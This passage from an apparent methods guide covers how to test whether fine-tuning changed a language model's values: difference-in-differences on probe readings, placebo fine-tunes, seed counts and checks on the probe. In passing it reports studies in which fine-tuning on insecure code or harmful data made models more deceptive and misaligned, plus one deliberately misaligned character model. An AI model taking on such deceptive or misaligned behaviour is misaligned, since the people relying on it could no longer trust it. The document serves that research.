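| Trained targets | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Trained controls | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
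| Held-out targets | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Held-out controls | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 |

The difference is 2.0 − 1.5 = 0.5 for the trained prompts and 1.4 − 0.9 = 0.5 for the held-out prompts. Subtracting cancels the effect of familiarity in the trained prompts, and the held-out prompts have no such effect, so the match between the two differences is evidence that familiarity isn't producing the result. With 50 prompts in each group and a standard deviation of 0.6 in the changes across prompts, each difference has a standard error of 0.12.

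In practice, the effects may not be additive. Suppose the readings rise by an extra 0.3 only on prompts that are both familiar and about poverty. The readings on trained targets then change by 2.3 and the trained difference becomes 0.8, while the held-out difference stays at 0.5. The extra 0.3 could reflect a value learned for those particular outcomes, memorized answers, or familiarity exaggerating a newly learned preference. For a claim about poverty in general, the researcher should report the held-out 0.5, because the 0.8 applies only to outcomes in the training data.

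Detecting an interaction like this takes more prompts than detecting either difference, because the interaction combines four averages. With 50 prompts per group, its standard error is 0.17, so an interaction of 0.3 would be less than two standard errors from zero. About 125 prompts per group would give an 80% chance of detecting it.

### What the subtraction assumes

The method works only if the targets and controls would have shifted alike without the value training. Let Δ⁰(x) be the change in the reading of x if the fine-tuning data had taught no new values. The assumption is

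mean of Δ⁰ over the targets = mean of Δ⁰ over the controls

Economists call this assumption parallel trends. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024) relied on it in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* to estimate how much training on a text raises the log-likelihood a model gives to that text. They subtracted the change on held-out texts from the change on trained texts. This method, difference-in-differences, lets the two groups start at different levels, as long as they would have moved in parallel without the training. If the training texts had been chosen at random, comparing the groups after training would be enough. Dai and colleagues used the same estimator to compare trained with held-out mathematics problems.

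The parallel trends assumption is harder to defend for value prompts. Lesci and colleagues studied models that saw their training texts in random order, but researchers can't randomly assign which prompts are about poverty. Target and control prompts will differ in subject, and possibly in ways that affect how training changes their readings.

If targets and controls start at different readings, their changes can still be compared when fine-tuning adds the same amount to every reading, but not when it multiplies them. Suppose the targets start at 0.8 and the controls at 0.2, and fine-tuning multiplies every reading by 1.5. The targets rise by 0.4 and the controls by 0.1, a difference of 0.3 even though the model's values haven't changed. Choosing controls with the same starting readings as the targets avoids this problem.

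Controls that gain less familiarity than the targets also inflate the estimate. If the researcher compares the trained targets with held-out controls, the difference is 2.0 − 0.9 = 1.1, of which 0.6 is due to familiarity. If the controls gained half as much familiarity as the targets, they would change by 1.2 and the difference would be 0.8. The gain in log-likelihood, F, helps reveal such a mismatch, though it can miss one.

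Spillover from the value training usually has the opposite effect. If training a model to favour less poverty also somewhat raises the value it assigns to libraries, the control readings might rise by an extra 0.2. The difference would then shrink to 2.0 − 1.7 = 0.3. If the training raised the value of everything by 0.5, the difference would be zero. This could happen when fine-tuning adds nearly the same vector to every prompt's activations, as in some of the LoRA runs that Wang, Engels and colleagues studied.

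Training can also lower the value the model places on the controls. In a forced choice between less poverty and a new library, teaching the model to prefer less poverty is the same as teaching it to prefer the library less. Utilities have no natural zero, so we can't tell from the model's choices whether the utility of less poverty rose or that of the library fell. A difference-in-differences therefore measures a change in relative value. Using several groups of controls on unrelated subjects makes it easier to see whether one group has shifted relative to the others.

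### Building a placebo fine-tune

No analysis of a single run can fully test the parallel trends assumption, because the researcher never sees what the same run would have done with different data. The closest substitute is a *placebo fine-tune*, a copy of the original model tuned on data of the same format and amount that do not teach the target values. If the assumption holds, targets and controls should change equally in the placebo. A difference near zero is reassuring only if its margin of error is small compared with the effect in the real run.

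The control fine-tune should use the same chat template, system prompt, items, number of appearances per item, example length, learning rate, adapter size and number of steps as the fine-tune being studied, and differ only in the answers. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues built controls of this kind in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) for 13 datasets that cause emergent misalignment. For 12 of them, the control data pair the harmful dataset's prompts with good answers instead of bad ones.

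The study fine-tuned eight models on each dataset and its control, then measured eight kinds of misbehaviour on questions outside the training subject. It divided each rise in the rate of misbehaviour by the largest possible rise, so 0 means no change and 1 means the model always misbehaves. The average was 0.233 for the 104 harmful fine-tunes and −0.023 for the 104 controls. This is strong evidence that most of the rise came from the answers in the training data, not from fine-tuning on those prompts.

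The results for deception show why the content of the control answers matters. The harmful fine-tunes raised deception by 0.429, while the controls lowered it by 0.114, a difference of 0.543. But the control answers were good ones, so they may have taught some honesty. In that case, the difference includes the effect of the good answers, and the effect of the harmful fine-tunes alone is smaller than 0.543.

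The control for insecure code is the only one with its own prompts. When Domingues and colleagues trained Ministral-3-14B on this control, the score rose by 0.275, while no other control raised it by more than 0.090. They suggest that training on code in general may explain part of this model's apparent misalignment after training on insecure code. But the control had little effect on the other seven models, so a mismatch in prompts is not enough to explain the result.

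For a run like the citizens' assembly, the researcher can build a placebo in several ways:

| Placebo data | What comparison with it removes | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The same questions, with the vote shares shuffled between them | Fingerprint, template, familiarity and the habit of answering with a letter | May teach the model to be indifferent |
| The same questions, answered from utilities reassigned to outcomes at random | The same effects, plus the effect of learning any consistent ranking | Teaches arbitrary values, so it needs several random reassignments |
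| The same questions, with the original model's own choices as answers | Familiarity and template effects, as far as they arise | May hardly change the model |
| The same pairs of outcomes, with a neutral question such as which description is longer | Fingerprint, template and familiarity with the outcomes | Leaves the wording of the value question unfamiliar |

The loss function explains two of these weaknesses. In the assembly run, the training signal on the gap between the two letters' scores is P(A) − p, where P(A) is the model's probability of answering "A" and p is the target. If p is the model's own probability, the signal is zero and the weights barely move, so this placebo will leave much weaker traces of fine-tuning than the real run. With shuffled targets, the signal is large but inconsistent, and unless the model memorizes individual questions, it minimizes the loss by giving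 the average vote share every time. If that average is near one half, training narrows the gaps between utilities. A poverty outcome that started above the controls will then fall toward them, and subtracting this fall will make the real effect look too large.

It helps to check that the control fine-tune changed the model about as much as the real training did, by comparing how far each moved the activations on unrelated text. *Compared to What?* (2026) makes a similar adjustment in experiments on edited prompts. It compares the effect of a targeted edit with that of a paraphrase, which it likens to a placebo, and takes into account how many tokens each one changes.

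Reinforcement learning needs a different placebo run because it trains on rewards instead of example answers. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained a model to reason in Greek and gave a control run random rewards. The share of replies that left out the required answer line fell from 24% to 2.5% with real rewards but stayed flat with random ones, so the improvement depended on what was rewarded.

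### Combining both kinds of control

We can combine the control prompts and the placebo by subtracting the placebo's target-minus-control difference from the real run's. The next table shows what this adds when the simple difference is wrong.

| Case | Trained targets | Trained controls | Difference | Difference in the placebo | Held-out difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All assumptions hold | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
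| Interaction of 0.3 on trained targets | 2.3 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Trained controls half as familiar | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Value training adds 0.2 to all controls | 2.0 | 1.7 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.3 |

Either an interaction or a mismatch in familiarity could produce the two differences in the real run, 0.8 and 0.5. The placebo distinguishes them because a mismatch in familiarity also appears there, while an interaction that depends on the value training does not. Subtracting 0.3 from 0.8 corrects the estimate for the less familiar controls.

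This subtraction doesn't remove spillover, because the placebo has none to subtract. Comparing the two fine-tuned models on one group of prompts at a time can reveal it. In the example, readings on the placebo's trained prompts all change by 1.5, so the real run exceeds the placebo by 0.5 on the targets and by 0.2 on the controls. Unlike the subtraction, this comparison doesn't cancel a shift that affects all of one model's readings, so it depends on the two runs having the same fingerprint.

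### Why one run of each is not enough

Fingerprints vary between runs. Zolfaghari could distinguish two control models almost perfectly, although neither had trained on anything related to honesty. Part of any difference between one value run and one placebo run may therefore come from the random seed, which sets the adapter's starting weights and the order of the data.

After several weeks of trying to improve their training data, Kirouane and Petrocheilos ran one configuration with three seeds and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on a Greek reasoning test. The 7.7-point range from changing only the seed was larger than any effect they had measured from changing the data or the training recipe.

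Safety measures also vary between seeds. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports harmfulness scores from 0.73 to 0.82 for a one-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned with five different seeds. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) used five seeds of Qwen2.5-32B. With four of them, between 2.88% and 5.50% of answers were misaligned after LoRA training on insecure code, compared with at most 0.25% after training on secure code. The fifth seed's rate after training on insecure code, inferred from the study's pooled total, was only about 0.1%. A researcher who had run only that seed would probably have concluded that the insecure code had no effect. Some of the spread may come from sampling, since each figure is based on 800 answers.

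To decide how many runs to make, Kirouane and Petrocheilos use a standard formula:

n ≥ 2 × [(1.96 + 1.28) × σ / δ]²

Here n is the number of seeds for each kind of training, σ is the standard deviation between seeds and δ is the effect to detect. Using n seeds gives a 90% chance of detecting the effect at the 5% level. With σ = 4.4 points, they would have needed about 11 seeds per configuration for their largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 for an effect of 3.2 points. These numbers are rough because σ is estimated from only three runs. If scores are normally distributed, the 95% interval for σ runs from about 2 to 28 points.

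In the running example, an effect of 0.5 would need four seeds of each kind if σ is 0.2, and 14 if σ is 0.4. Suppose three value runs give trained differences of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and three placebo runs give −0.1, 0.0 and 0.1. The estimated effect is 0.5, with a 95% interval from about 0.1 to 0.9. An interval based only on the 50 prompts per group in a single value run would be narrower, about 0.3 to 0.7, because it ignores variation between seeds. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) likewise treats the training run as the unit of replication and counts several checkpoints from one run as repeated measurements of that run.

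Giving each value run and its placebo the same seed should cancel some of this variation. Domingues and colleagues used only one seed for each combination of model and dataset, and they describe the controls inconsistently, saying in one place that a control shares the harmful run's seed and in another that it has a different one. Their average over 104 pairs is much more reliable than the result for any one pair.

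### Checks that do not rely on the frozen probe

Even a difference that remains after both kinds of control shows only that the readings changed in a way specific to the target prompts. To connect this change to values, the researcher should measure the fine-tuned model's choices again, preferably with a type of answer not used in training.

The probe's readings estimate utilities, so the new choices can test whether a relative rise of 0.5 in the target's reading reflects a change in preference. Suppose a poverty outcome and a control had equal utilities before fine-tuning, so the model chose each half the time, and their variances add up to 1. If the poverty outcome's utility rises by 0.5 relative to the control's, the model should now choose it with probability Φ(0.5), or about 69%. If the share is still 50% over several hundred questions, the reading probably changed for a reason other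 than preference.

The researcher can also fit new utilities and calculate their difference-in-differences. The subtraction removes any constant added to one model's utilities but not a change of scale. Gilg and colleagues handled scale by subtracting each persona's average utility and dividing by the standard deviation before comparing topics. This can mislead if fine-tuning changed the utilities of many outcomes, because those changes also affect the standard deviation. It is safer to calculate the average and standard deviation from outcomes that the training was unlikely to affect.

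A probe refitted on the fine-tuned model is mainly useful for diagnosing the frozen probe. On Gilg and colleagues' sadistic Qwen model, the frozen probe failed while a refitted one worked fairly well. Transfer also failed in the other direction, with the probe trained on the sadistic model correlating at only 0.05 with the original model's utilities when applied to the original model. After a failure like this, even a large difference-in-differences from the frozen probe would be hard to interpret.

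A text-encoder baseline tests whether a prompt's content is enough to predict its utility. Gilg and colleagues used one to check the reversal in Gemma's readings under the prompt describing an evil character. The encoder's readings for harmful replies stayed below those for harmless ones, though the gap narrowed from 3.23 to 1.01. So the text of the conversation didn't explain the reversal, at least as this encoder represented it. But when a prompt told the model to lie, the encoder's readings of true and false statements reversed. Gilg and colleagues note that an encoder probe trained on utilities may learn some evaluation of its own.

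The baseline encoder receives the same text before and after fine-tuning, so its reading can't change, and any change in the value probe's reading will be larger. A fairer test is to train a probe on the encoder's vectors to predict the fine-tuned model's utilities, and compare it with a probe refitted on the model's own activations. If the encoder probe predicts utilities on held-out topics as well as the refitted probe does, the refitted probe may be detecting only what the prompts are about.

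### A test on models with trained characters

Gilg and colleagues also tested a frozen probe on fine-tuned models without persona prompts. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) made these models in *Open Character Training* by giving Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct eleven different characters, including a sarcastic, a loving and a misaligned one. They wrote about ten first-person statements for each character. Another model answered prompts in character, and they trained Llama to favour those replies over its own. They then trained it on 12,000 transcripts in which it described itself or talked to a copy of itself.

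Gilg and colleagues measured the utilities of the Instruct model and all eleven variants on 1,000 sampled tasks. They trained a probe on the Instruct model's activations and applied it unchanged to each variant. Their baseline was again the correlation between the Instruct model's utilities and the variant's, which represents a probe that recovers only the original preferences.

The probe beat the baseline for all eleven characters, with the largest gain for the misaligned variant. That variant's utilities correlated at −0.14 with the original model's, but at 0.25 with the probe's readings. This is evidence that the old direction partly ranks tasks by the new preferences, even when they conflict with the old ones. But a correlation of 0.25 accounts for only about 6% of the variance in the utilities, so most of the new ranking is missing from the readings.

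Beating −0.14 is easy for this variant, because a probe that returned random numbers would have a correlation near zero. The correlation of 0.25 is meaningful because it is well above zero.

Picking the best layer may have inflated the results somewhat. Gilg and colleagues tried five layers and report results for both a fixed layer, 16, and the best layer for each character. The advantage they report over the baseline is at the best layer. With 1,000 tasks, the highest of five independent correlations whose true value is zero would average about 0.04, so chance selection can't explain 0.25. Selection could still matter for characters with small gains. Choosing the layer on one half of the tasks and testing it on the other half would remove the problem.

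The comparison also lacks the original model's readings. Suppose the probe's readings in the Instruct model correlate with that model's utilities at 0.87, as they did on Gemma. Given the correlation of −0.14 between the two models' utilities, the original readings could still correlate with the misaligned variant's utilities at anything from about −0.61 to 0.37. In principle, then, they could have predicted the variant's utilities at 0.25 before any fine-tuning. Correlating the original readings with the variant's utilities would show whether the change in activations improved the prediction.

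All of these results concern rankings. Like AUC, a correlation ignores the level and scale of the readings, so it doesn't show whether a rise of 0.5 in a fine-tuned model's reading means a rise of 0.5 in utility. Maiya and colleagues scored how strongly each model preferred to display about 150 traits, and the scores spread out considerably after character training. If task readings spread out in the same way, the gap between targets and controls could widen even if their order stayed the same.

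The eleven models could provide a rough control for the level of the probe readings, since all of them went through the same kind of training. A researcher could subtract the average change across the other characters from the change in the misaligned one. This would remove much of the change that the training procedure causes in every model, but it would not completely isolate misalignment, because other characters, such as the loving one, also involve values.

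### Matching results to conclusions

The table applies when the researcher has target and control prompts, both trained and held out, in several formats, as well as repeated placebo runs and new choice measurements.

| Pattern | Conclusion it allows | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Targets rise more than controls, both trained and held out, in several formats; the placebo shows no gap; choices move the same way | Fine-tuning raised the value of the target topic relative to the controls | The exact size of the change, and whether it extends to other topics |
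| Only the trained targets rise more than their controls | Fine-tuning changed how the model represents those outcomes | Whether it memorized answers or came to value those particular outcomes |
| The gap appears in one format only | The change in the readings depends on that format | Whether the preference depends on the format or the probe fails in the others; new choices in each format can help decide |
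| Controls move as much as targets | The readings give no evidence of a change specific to the target topic | Whether the common shift is a side effect of training or a value that spread to everything; the placebo can help decide |
| The placebo shows the same gap as the real run | The preferences in the data are not needed to produce the gap | Whether a small change in values remains, hidden by variation between seeds |
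| Readings move but choices do not | Activations changed along the probe's direction, with no evidence of a changed preference | Whether the probe picked up something else or the choice questions missed a real change |
| Choices move but readings do not | The model answers differently | Whether the frozen probe missed a new preference or training taught a habit of answering |
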